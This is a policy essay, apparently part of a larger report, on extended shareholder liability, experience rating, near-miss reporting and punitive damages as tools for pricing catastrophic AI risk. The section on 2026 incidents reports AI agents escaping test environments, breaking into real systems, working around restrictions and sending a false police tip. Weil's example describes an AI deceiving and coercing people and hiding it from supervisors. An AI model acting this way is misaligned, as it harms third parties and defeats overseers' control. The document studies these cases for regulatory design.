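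The comparison with AI has limits. Many bank shareholders managed the bank or lived nearby, and thousands of banks failed, so owners could see that the threat was real. Congress also gave up double liability when it introduced federal deposit insurance, although the two could have worked together. It let banks issue shares without the extra liability from 1933 and drop it from old shares in July 1937. *Extended Shareholder Liability for Systematically Important Financial Institutions* (Romano, Enriques and Macey, 2020) takes up the idea again for the largest financial companies.

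### What a 52% collection rate would achieve

If there were no backstop and the owners of the $200 billion developer had unlimited pro rata liability, they would owe another $800 billion after the trillion-dollar disaster. If victims could collect all of it, halving the chance of the disaster would save the company and its owners an expected $500 million a year, exactly what it is worth to society. They would therefore pay $300 million for the safety measure.

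At the national banks' collection rate of 52%, the owners would pay $416 billion on top of the $200 billion they had already lost. The measure would then save them $308 million a year, just enough to justify its cost. With only double liability and the same collection rate, the measure would save them $152 million a year, and they would refuse it.

The effect on scaling is weaker. If victims collected 52% of the extra liability, the new model that earns $1 billion a year before accidents would cost the company and its owners an expected $836 million, so they would still build it. They would abandon it only if they expected victims to collect about three-quarters.

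### How owners could escape

Some bank shareholders tried to avoid double liability by nominally selling their shares to an associate who could not pay, while agreeing that they remained the real owners. Tufts and Tufts describe court cases over such sales and over dead shareholders' estates. Courts also held the owners of holding companies personally liable. More than 50 Supreme Court decisions helped settle the rules, so an AI law would need clearer wording than the original statute, which left enforcement to later Congresses.

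A more serious problem is that dangerous businesses might end up with owners who have little to lose, whom Hansmann and Kraakman call "high rollers". In 1990 a Texas oil trader offered to take legal ownership of refiners' oil while it was at sea, for at least 20 cents a barrel, and said he was ready to move to Switzerland to keep his assets away from US courts. Hansmann and Kraakman expect few people to be suitable, because a high roller must be rich enough to satisfy lenders, too poor to pay the damages, and able to run the business. They add that a chemical plant is hard to buy with borrowed money because its equipment has little value elsewhere.

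That reassurance applies less well to AI. A data centre's chips can run another company's models, so lenders readily accept them as collateral. This makes an AI developer more like an oil tanker, which Hansmann and Kraakman list among the assets easiest to shift to such owners. Large companies could also let small laboratories train dangerous models and buy only those that proved safe, as the article imagines drug companies doing. Hansmann and Kraakman would address these tactics with direct safety rules or compulsory insurance in the affected industry.

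Investors can also hedge. An option to sell shares at a fixed price protects the value of a holding, but shareholders would need insurance to cover a bill that arrives after the shares are worthless. Hansmann and Kraakman expect insurers to offer this insurance and see that as an advantage, since insurers would study the company's risks and victims could collect from a few insurers instead of thousands of shareholders. But they were writing about ordinary corporate accidents, and few insurers would accept part of an $800 billion AI loss.

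US courts may be unable to make foreign investors pay. The law professor Joseph Grundfest objected that shares would move to investors beyond those courts' power. Janet Cooper Alexander, also a law professor, argued that individual states could not impose the rule because their courts lack power over shareholders elsewhere, though she thought a federal law could work. Hansmann and Kraakman replied to her in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*. Abu Dhabi's MGX has already invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. A programme could make investors commit the extra money in advance, just as backers of venture capital funds promise cash that the fund can call for later. It could then require foreign investors to deposit some of that money in the United States.

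In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki instead proposes a federal law that would make whoever controlled a company at the time of its wrongful act liable for the harm, whether or not that person owned shares. Victims could usually enforce this in one lawsuit, while pro rata shareholder liability could require thousands. The rule could pay for a catastrophe only if the controller were rich, but it would at least expose the person making the decisions to loss.

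Extended liability would also make it more expensive for a developer to raise money. Hansmann and Kraakman accept this, because the purpose is to make share prices reflect the harm. In the example, full liability would cost the owners an extra $800 million a year, or 0.4% of the company's value, so investors who wanted a 10% return would ask for about 10.4%. If they thought the chance of the worst disaster was 1% a year instead of 0.1%, they would ask for about 14%, and many projects would lose their funding. Overestimating the risk could therefore stop useful work, while underestimating it would leave the developer free to expand. The historical evidence is mildly reassuring. California's economy grew under unlimited liability, and Koudijs and colleagues found no evidence that reducing bankers' liability had led to more investment.

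### When a larger A makes no difference

Extended liability raises A, the most the company and its owners can lose, but a backstop can make the increase irrelevant. The table shows the example developer's expected yearly payment before and after double liability raises A from $200 billion to $400 billion, assuming the owners pay in full.

| Terms of the backstop | A = $200 billion | A = $400 billion |
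|---|---|---|
| $15 billion retention only | $95 million | $95 million |
| With 10% coinsurance | $207.5 million | $207.5 million |
| With 40% coinsurance | $336 million | $536 million |
| With recourse that succeeds 30% of the time | $192.5 million | $252.5 million |
| With certain forfeiture | $420 million | $620 million |

If the developer owes only its retention, or 10% of the losses above it, the company can pay in full and its shareholders owe nothing extra, even if the law gives them unlimited liability. Double liability adds deterrence only when coinsurance, recourse or forfeiture can make the developer owe more than $200 billion.

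Double liability also restores the incentive to limit the worst disaster, which a 40% coinsurance share alone would remove. If the owners could pay another $200 billion, halving the trillion-dollar loss would save them and the company $191 million a year.

The extra liability would have to be based on the shares' market value before the disaster. Under the old banking formula, bank owners owed up to the par value of their shares, the nominal amount printed on the certificate. Modern startups often set par value at a tiny fraction of a cent, so double liability on that basis would raise almost nothing.

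### Who owns and runs AI developers

OpenAI's ownership shows how unevenly such a rule would work. When the company restructured in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the shares and kept control, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Those proportions have changed with later fundraising. If the example developer had the same owners, its $800 billion shortfall would divide as follows:

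- Microsoft would owe $216 billion, which would be painful but which a company worth trillions of dollars could probably raise.
- The foundation would owe $208 billion, and could pay little of it because its main asset would be worthless shares in the developer.
- Employees and other investors would owe $376 billion between them.

An engineer with $10 million of shares would lose them and owe another $40 million. Her savings are probably less diversified than a pension fund's, and she may have had nothing to do with the failure. Many engineers would ask for cash instead of shares or move to a safer employer. Lawmakers could exempt staff below a certain rank, but that would remove the pressure from the people most likely to notice a problem.

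Employees can already reduce their exposure by selling shares. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a $500 billion valuation. The sales were legitimate, and under limited liability the sellers would keep that money even after a later disaster. A deferral rule could require senior staff to keep part of their shares for several years after a model's release, though it would need an exception for people who leave because they think the company is unsafe.

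At some developers, the people in control have a much smaller share of the financial exposure, or none. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes at Meta with roughly 13% of the shares, so under a pro rata rule he would owe 13% of any shortfall from a decision he could make alone. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares can choose most of the board. Neither clawbacks nor shareholder liability would give those trustees a financial reason to be careful. But the trust is designed so that they also gain nothing when the company grows, and this could restrain scaling better than a threat to take money away, provided that the trustees were willing to overrule the managers.

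OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to weigh the public interest against profit. Delaware law does not let members of the public sue the directors for failing to do so. The form lets directors slow development at some cost to shareholders, but does not make the directors pay if they refuse.

In 2025, both companies began preparing for possible stock market listings. A listing would subject them to Sarbanes-Oxley and Rule 10D-1, whose clawbacks are triggered by accounting restatements. It would also create the public share price on which Hansmann and Kraakman rely, which outside investors could push down if they doubted a developer's safety. But a listing would also make it easier for founders and staff to sell their shares, usually after about six months, long before anyone knows whether the latest model was safe.

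None of the 2025 and 2026 AI backstop proposals discussed earlier includes a pay clawback or extends liability to shareholders. They concentrate on the company, its insurers and its rivals. A clawback would not be difficult to add, since a developer could agree to one as a condition of cover, with a confirmed safety violation as the trigger. It would make managers more willing to follow the programme's rules, but those who did would still earn more by releasing larger models sooner. To change that, the conditions of cover would have to govern how managers earn their bonuses, for instance by forbidding bonuses tied to release dates or to the amount of computing power used.

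## Can terms follow near-misses when no catastrophe has happened?

A backstop might run for decades without paying for a catastrophe, but the state would still have to decide each year what terms each developer deserved. Insurers face an easier version of this problem when a policy comes up for renewal, because they have seen the customer's claims. The actuarial textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) explains that this history can reveal what the insurer could not see when it first set the price. Adjusting the premium to match the record is called experience rating. Some insurers refund part of the old premium after a good year, but outside life insurance they more often lower the next one.

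An AI developer's record would consist mainly of incidents that did little damage, such as an agent breaking out of its test environment. A programme could raise the developer's fee or retention after each one. Unlike forfeiture, this would not require proof that the developer had broken a rule.

### How much weight a record deserves

One bad year may be bad luck, so actuaries combine a customer's own record with the average for similar customers:

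new estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × class average

The weight Z, known as credibility, depends on the number of years of data, n, and a constant, k:

Z = n/(n + k)

The constant is larger when more of the variation in firms' records comes from chance rather than from real differences in safety.

Suppose AI developers average four serious incidents a year, k is 3, and one developer has ten incidents in its first year. Z, the weight given to the developer's own record, is then 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. The developer's estimated rate is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4, or 5.5 incidents a year. That is 37.5% above the average, so the developer would pay a 37.5% surcharge. After a second year with ten incidents, Z would rise to 40% and the surcharge to 60%.

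The surcharge matters only if the charge it is applied to is large. For the $200 billion developer in the running example, a fair premium for the first $500 million of losses is $12.5 million a year, so a 37.5% surcharge adds less than $5 million. Raising a $15 billion retention by the same proportion would add about $28 million to the developer's expected yearly payment. But if the state charged the full $1,220 million fee for all three of the developer's risks, the surcharge would be $457.5 million. That would justify the $300 million safety measure, provided the measure also brought the number of incidents back to the average.

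The same formula is almost useless for catastrophes. Suppose the average developer causes one every 1,000 years and k is 1,000, which already allows for some developers being several times as dangerous as others. After ten years without a catastrophe, Z is 10/1,010, or about 1%, and the estimated annual chance falls from 0.1% to 0.099%. A reckless developer would get the same discount as a careful one. If a catastrophe happened in the tenth year, the estimate would double, but only after the harm had occurred.

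Nuclear insurers had this problem in 1971. Since 1959 they had earned about $47 million in premiums for damage to plants and lost only about $15 million, but they were now selling policies with limits of $100 million. McClure's *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance* describes the solution of a committee of five actuaries, who gave full weight to the first $5 million of every loss. Above that, they used the credibility formula with premiums in place of years and a k of $500 million, which gave the record of large losses a weight of only about 10% in the early years.

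The formula kept rates stable, but it could raise them more for several small losses than for one much larger loss. A single $50 million loss in 1972 would have put rates 6% above the standard level, while $12 million of smaller losses would have put them 12.7% above it. The formula also applied equally to every plant, whatever its history, because the committee thought that rating plants individually would make rates either swing wildly or barely respond. A careful owner therefore received the same discount as a careless one. An AI programme that relied on catastrophic losses would have even less data, so it would need other evidence to distinguish between developers.

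### Do small incidents predict large ones?

Near-misses are more common than disasters, so a programme can learn from them sooner. But they are useful only if firms that have more of them are also more likely to cause a catastrophe. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, executives from BP and the rig's owner were on board, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. That record reflected how well the crew avoided falls and crushed fingers, but it was a poor measure of the risk of a blowout. Counting a chatbot's wrong answers could mislead an AI regulator in the same way.

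Insurers can also ignore a warning. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that terrorist attacks before 2001 caused hundreds of millions of dollars in losses, yet US insurers kept covering terrorism under ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission improves on counting by estimating how likely an incident was to damage the reactor core, given which safety systems had failed and which still worked. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor's lid. Nobody was hurt, but the commission later estimated that the plant's condition had created about a 0.6% chance of core damage.

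If an AI regulator could estimate how likely an incident was to become a catastrophe, it would charge $100 million for one that had a 1-in-10,000 chance of becoming a trillion-dollar disaster. Nuclear engineers can make such estimates because they know most of the steps between a broken pipe and a meltdown. AI researchers disagree about what the equivalent steps are, and they have no catastrophes to check their answers against.

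Some evidence suggests that insurers can judge rare risks. A 1981 study cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in every 20,000 years. A 1992 study of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. But estimating the average risk well doesn't show that insurers can tell which reactors are most dangerous.

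Insurers need inspections to adjust terms after near-misses. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) inspects nuclear plants to supplement inspections by federal regulators and the industry, according to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*. The surcharges based on ANI's inspections correlate with federal inspection reports and with the industry's private safety index. This agreement is reassuring, although all three groups of inspectors could be missing the same danger.

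### Grading a plant before it has an accident

The private index comes from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US reactor owners created after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied it in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. Every two years, INPO sent each nuclear site a team of about 20 people, many on loan from other operators, and graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites were graded 1, 40% to 50% were graded 2, and 10% to 15% were graded 3 or 4. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

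Once a year, INPO's president read out the grades in a closed room to the chief executives of all 26 operators. Any executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

Top-rated sites also paid less for insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that covers its members for damage to their own plants and lost power sales. NEIL could look at the grades in INPO's office but not take copies away. An operator that left INPO would have had to prove to NEIL that it had equally good supervision, and would probably have lost its cover. None had tried. Members also have a stake in one another's grades, because NEIL has a contractual right to charge each of them ten times its annual premium after large losses, according to the credit-rating agency AM Best.

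Safety improved a great deal under this system. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says that the typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, and that most plants had none by the time of the report. The worker accident rate fell by a factor of seven. But INPO was describing its own success, and federal regulation also became much stricter after Three Mile Island. Operators had another reason to avoid shutdowns, since an idle reactor earns nothing. Nobody has separated the effect of the premiums from these other causes.

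Peer pressure may have mattered more than the premiums. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. Federal regulators eventually closed the plant, and a panel of industry executives condemned the owner's plan for restarting it. Several of the owner's top managers lost their jobs. Losing a job is a more immediate threat to an executive than a clawback after a disaster that will probably never happen.

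An AI programme could grade how a company works instead of counting its accidents, as the nuclear industry does, but its inspectors would need longer to acquire the knowledge that nuclear inspectors have. Reactors use a small number of designs that change slowly, so an engineer from one plant can recognise bad practice at another. Frontier developers change their models and methods several times a year, and many of the people qualified to judge them work for competitors.

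### When firms pay for what they report

NEIL relies on grades from inspectors who visit the plant. Experience rating based on a company's own reports has a serious weakness, because the company can lower its costs by reporting fewer incidents instead of having fewer.

Workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees who are injured at work, shows that tying premiums to past claims, known as experience rating, can both improve safety and encourage employers to suppress claims. A 2007 review led by Emile Tompa, a Canadial health economist, found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries. But in a study of Quebec firms, Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon found that it led employers both to do more about safety and to fight claims more aggressively. A drop in claims can therefore overstate the drop in injuries. Many US states count only 30% of the cost of a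 claim if the worker needed medical care but lost no wages, so employers gain less by hiding minor injuries.

Aviation went further and stopped penalizing people for what they report. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

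The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then asked pilots to report such mistakes, but many did not trust the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA has collected the reports instead, removing the names before sharing them, and it has received more than two million. The FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and has not broken the rules in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

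CSIS wants the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to build an AI incident database on this model. Trout and colleagues also propose voluntary, anonymous reporting to NIST, but they would require disclosure of severe incidents, as US securities regulators require listed companies to disclose serious cyberattacks.

Anonymous reports help people learn from incidents, but the state can't use them to raise a developer's fee because they don't show which developer had the incident. Anonymity is also harder to keep among five AI companies than among thousands of pilots, because a detailed account of how a model escaped might identify its maker. INPO publishes lessons to its members without naming the site, while NEIL sees the grades in private. An AI programme could separate lessons from grades in the same way.

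### The incidents of 2026

AI developers have already produced the kind of record that such a programme would use. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed four cases between July 30 and September 9 in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

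Anthropic reported another group of incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case a model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police.

A programme would first need a rule for counting incidents. Anthropic's summer disclosures are one incident if the rule counts the configuration mistake, or four if it counts each break-in. With the earlier numbers, and nothing else on its record that year, Anthropic would get a discount of about 19% for one incident and pay the average price for four. A rule that counted only deployed models would leave out all four break-ins, even though a test that reaches real victims is dangerous however the company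 classifies it.

Scoring by actual damage would make almost all of these incidents trivial. The police's system marked the false tip as spam, and Anthropic described the impact of the October cases as minimal. Scoring by what could have happened would rank them differently. In one of the summer cases, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where strangers could have installed it. The score should be higher because Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though the lack of any attempt at concealment that Anthropic could find should reduce it. The police tip could not have led to a catastrophe, but Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, so it might deserve a high score as evidence of weak monitoring.

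Anthropic made these judgments about its own models. If a higher score cost money, every developer would have a reason to describe its incidents more favourably, so the programme would need its own investigators with access to the logs.

The number of incidents also depends on how much a company tests. Suppose one developer runs 10 million tests and has ten escapes, while another runs one million and has four. The first has more escapes, but its escape rate is a quarter of the second's. If the programme charged for each incident, the first developer would pay more and could cut its bill by testing less. Changes to how a company tests can also affect the count. After its October review, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a sensible precaution that would improve the company's record without making its models safer.

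For models already in use, the usual solution is to estimate incidents per unit of activity and multiply by the amount of activity. Workers' compensation premiums, for example, rise with a firm's payroll. Trout and colleagues have tried a first step for AI by comparing an index of reported incidents with an index of usage. A developer that doubled the use of its models would then pay twice as much if its incident rate stayed the same. Experience rating could therefore charge developers for wider deployment, but not directly for training a larger model, which might be more dangerous even before anyone outside the company had used it.

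Even a crude formula might help. The law professors Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff expect AI insurers to struggle to price an individual company's technical risk and to rely instead on easily verified measures, such as the scale of its operations. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that such a premium could still limit the amount of activity, even if it did little to reward care.

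The speed of AI development limits how much anyone can learn from past incidents. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, so last year's incidents may involve models that are no longer in use. If only one year of data is still relevant, n never rises above 1, and Z in the earlier example stays at 25% however long the programme runs. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use performance test scores in place of claims data. Each new model would bring new scores, but developers could train their models to do well on the tests used to set the price.

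### Paying for silence, or for disclosure

In the earlier example, each extra incident raises the estimate by a quarter of an incident, or 6.25% of the average. On a fee of $1,220 million, reporting one incident costs the developer about $76 million. If outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering a hidden incident, hiding it costs an average of only $15 million. To make reporting cheaper, the state would have to add a concealment penalty of at least $305 million.

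Some near-misses are much more likely to be discovered than others. Hugging Face could notice an intruder in its own systems and complain, whereas only the developer would know that an agent had tried to escape and failed. Failed attempts may be more useful as warnings because there should be more of them.

States have begun to require reports of serious incidents. Illinois's rule gives developers 72 hours. California's 2025 law on frontier AI allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A short deadline gets information to the authorities while they can still act, but it doesn't speed up detection if it runs from when the company learns of the incident. The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. California's law covers loss of control of a model when it causes death or injury, so it would miss a break-in that hurt nobody.

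In October 2026 the White House's AI task force warned developers that they had to report and fix security incidents or face unspecified consequences. A month later it reversed course and advised limiting regulatory liability for 12 months. According to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026), which quotes no official by name, the reason was that the old standards for taking action after cyber incidents might discourage companies from sharing information.

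A year of leniency may not be enough to change what companies record. A developer that reports an incident in the eleventh month will want to know whether a regulator could use the report after the year ends. Victims could also still sue and might use the report as evidence.

A backstop could make a more durable promise by charging only for incidents that the developer failed to report. Reporting would then cost the developer nothing, so a much smaller penalty for concealment would be enough to make it worthwhile. But the developer would also pay nothing for allowing the incident to happen. A company could have 20 escapes a year, report each one on time and keep the same terms as a company that had none.

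Charging for repeated incidents would deal with much of this. The programme could charge nothing for the first report of a problem, set a deadline for fixing it, and raise the developer's fee if the same failure happened again. The developer would then have a reason to report the problem and to fix it. The FAA's five-year condition works on a similar principle. Developers and the state would instead dispute what counts as the same failure. A developer would say that a second escape through different software was new, and the state might say that both came from giving agents internet access too freely.

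Prices could also depend on inspections, as at NEIL, and an incident would affect the price only if the developer hid it. This would probably discourage reporting the least, but it would require inspectors good enough to find the problems that an incident would otherwise have revealed.

### Punitive damages for near-misses

Courts could also charge developers for near-misses. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes using punitive damages to make developers pay for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe happens, when a related but smaller harm brings them to court.

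Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial and cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court awards them $10 million in compensation, and also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, which the court splits among the participants as punitive damages of $20 million each.

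The arithmetic resembles how nuclear regulators score an incident by what it could have become. But an award of $2 billion would fully charge the developer for the risk only if every such deployment ended in a lawsuit. If one in ten did, the award would have to be $20 billion for the developer to pay an average of $2 billion per deployment.

Besides his doubts about finding suitable cases and sending developers a clear signal, Trout objects that such awards would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. He adds that because the risks are so uncertain, courts' estimates would vary widely and leave out much of what experts know, so a developer might find it less risky to spend money on lawyers than on safety.

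Weil concedes much of the legal point. US courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards many times larger than the compensation, whereas his example has a ratio of 200 to 1. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages, which the courts eventually cut to $507.5 million. Weil thinks state courts can change their approach, but he would prefer legislation because developers need to know the rule before they decide what to build.

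On the estimates, he replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some judgment of how large the risk is. A jury would at least make that judgment after seeing how a system had failed, while a regulator has to make it beforehand. That is a fair reply to Trout, whose own fee relies on experts' forecasts. The two ideas could be combined by having a panel of experts, instead of a jury, decide what a near-miss was worth.

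A harder problem is that developers might learn to prevent the near-misses without preventing the catastrophe. They could train a model never to deceive volunteers in a drug trial without fixing whatever made it deceptive. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts this danger. He would base the award largely on how far preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. Damages would then be highest for the incidents that developers could not cheaply suppress, but courts would need to know a great deal about why the model had failed. He also accepts that the method fails if a catastrophe is likely to happen without a smaller harm first. Experience rating has both weaknesses too.

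A backstop could unintentionally cancel much of the effect of punitive damages. In the running example, the $40 billion of punitive damages needed after the $1 billion loss would bring the total award to $41 billion. If the programme covered every kind of damages above a $15 billion retention, the state would pay $26 billion, and the developer's expected cost from the smaller loss would drop from $820 million a year to $300 million. In nuclear power, Congress kept the government from having to pay punitive damages by barring them against any company the government has agreed to indemnify. To keep Weil's incentive, an AI programme would have to allow punitive damages but refuse to cover them.

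## Is there evidence that firms with more to lose take more care?

When accidents fall after an industry's exposure to loss rises, the same firms may be taking more care, the most dangerous firms may have closed, or the industry may be doing less of the dangerous activity. The distinction matters for AI because the industry has only a few leading developers and because scaling is mainly a choice about how much of an activity to do. The two studies that best separate these explanations are about leaking fuel tanks and abandoned oil wells.

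### Michigan closes its backstop

In the late 1980s, the federal government began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly gas stations, to show that they could pay for a leak. An owner could buy at least $1 million of private cover or join a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana created almost identical funds, which got most of their money from fuel taxes. Such funds typically charged about $100 per tank a year, whether the tank was rusting steel or new fibreglass.

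By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and made owners buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared the yearly number of leaks per 100 sites before and after the change.

| Sites | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
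|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, all | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 |
| Illinois, all | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 |
| Michigan, open throughout | 8.08 | 3.51 | 4.57 |
| Illinois, open throughout | 6.27 | 3.72 | 2.55 |

Yin and colleagues estimate that Michigan avoided about 3,200 leaks over eight years, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up. They assume that Michigan's leak rate would otherwise have fallen by as many leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's did. If it would instead have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, Michigan avoided only about 2,000 leaks.

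The share of sites still operating fell by almost the same amount in both states, so the total number of closures does not explain the difference. About half of Michigan's extra improvement came from sites that stayed open. The rest came from sites that eventually closed, which had leaked more often in Michigan than in Illinois. The sites that stayed open in Michigan also cut their number of tanks by 16%, so their improvement may reflect less activity as well as more care.

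Private insurance left owners with little of the cost of a leak. Typical deductibles were $5,000 to $10,000, while the average clean-up cost $125,000. The main change was that owners paid more each year for a dangerous tank. In 2004 one insurer charged as little as $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. At that insurer's prices, replacing three 25-year-old tanks a year early would save about $3,300 in premiums, while spending the money sooner would cost roughly $2,700. The result supports charging for risk in advance, as Trout proposes for AI, more than a large retention.

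Yin and colleagues also report evidence that supports the doubts about forfeiture. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency told them that state funds with the power to limit cover for rule-breakers did not always use it. Owners and legislators saw the money as an entitlement, and refusing to pay would have delayed the clean-up.

The study's main weakness is that only one state, Michigan, changed its policy. Michigan had older tanks and a higher leak rate at the start, so it had more room to improve. Every state also faced a 1998 federal deadline for upgrading old tanks. Private insurance gave owners a new reason to hide leaks, since one insurer raised premiums by 10% to 20% after a leak. Yin and colleagues doubt that many did, because the fine for not reporting was $11,000 a day and buyers normally tested a site before purchase. They wanted other researchers to repeat the study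 in nine more states that had closed their funds to new claims.

A companion paper, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), explains why insurance might work better than fines here. It finds that small firms can escape fines after a leak by going bankrupt, and that firms ignore rules requiring them to manage the risk.

### Texas drillers post bonds

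In 2001, Texas passed a law to stop small oil and gas companies from using bankruptcy to avoid cleanup costs. It required every operator to post a bond, a guarantee from another company that money would be available if the operator failed to clean up. The rule took effect for each operator when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Because the state assigned the renewal months, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) could compare the output of operators that already needed a bond with that of operators that did not yet.

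The rule drove out mainly small firms. Boomhower gives the percentage of established operators that left the industry, by size:

| Operators by size | Year before the rule took effect | Year it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Output at the smallest 80% of firms fell by about 5% once they needed a bond. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records, though some high-cost production stopped.

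Violations of water-protection rules also fell by about 23%, and well blowouts fell by 69%, or 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. Departing firms abandoned 65% fewer wells per lease they had operated. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers committed fewer violations after the law, while large drillers' record did not change. The judgment-proof theory predicts this difference, because the large firms already had assets to lose.

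The study measures exit and activity more convincingly than care. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies, so the fall in blowouts may reflect safer drilling, the departure of bad operators or both. The estimates for violations and blowouts also compare outcomes before and after June 2001, when the legislature passed the law. No operator had to comply until the following March, but operators may have improved early because a good record made a bond cheaper. Boomhower checked the state's other new oil and gas rules from that time and found none that seemed likely to explain the improvement.

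The bonds were small compared with the losses an AI catastrophe could cause. A bond seller's page, *Texas Oil and Gas Operations Blanket Performance Bond*, lists amounts from $25,000 to $250,000. The bonds also did not end the problem of abandoned wells. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that nearly 8,900 inactive wells had no established owner because the company was bankrupt or no longer existed, and that Texas had passed another law requiring owners to plug old wells. Some of those wells may date from before the bond rule.

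### Banks, insurers and reactors

Research on deposit insurance covers much larger firms but is weaker evidence of why losses changed. Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache (2000), in *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?*, studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997. They concluded that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking systems less stable, especially where institutions were weak. The harm was greater where the insurance covered more and where the government ran it. This mildly supports coinsurance, which reduces cover, but comparing whole countries is a weak test of any one feature and cannot show whether individual banks became less careful or simply lent more. Countries with fragile banks may also be more likely to adopt deposit insurance.

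Deposit insurance can prevent a crisis as well as cause one, since insured savers have less reason to join a run. *Banking Instability and Deposit Insurance* therefore separates instability that begins with a run from other kinds. In a 2014 study of the global financial crisis, Deniz Anginer, Asli Demirguc-Kunt and Min Zhu found that generous deposit insurance made banks safer during the crisis, but that this benefit was smaller than the harm from making them riskier in normal years.

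A written promise can even reduce risk if it replaces a vaguer and wider one. In a 2004 study of European banks, Reint Gropp and Jukka Vesala concluded that explicit deposit insurance could limit moral hazard by making it credible that creditors it did not cover would lose money. This supports the idea that a written AI backstop could be stricter than an unwritten one. But the effect appeared only at smaller banks, and other research on individual banks found that the largest did not change their capital when a country adopted deposit insurance. Large banks may have expected a rescue whatever the law promised, and leading AI developers may expect the same.

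The evidence that Trout and colleagues cite against the US terrorism programme covers only one kind of moral hazard, which is in how insurers spread their risks. Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2011), in *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance*, used data on hundreds of companies' policies to compare how widely insurers spread their terrorism risks, which the government reinsures for free, with how widely they spread ordinary property risks. They found that the federal programme led insurers to diversify less. An insurer with too many policies in one place is taking more risk with public money, but this does not make an attack more likely. The study is therefore better evidence of how an AI insurer might behave under a backstop than of how a developer would.

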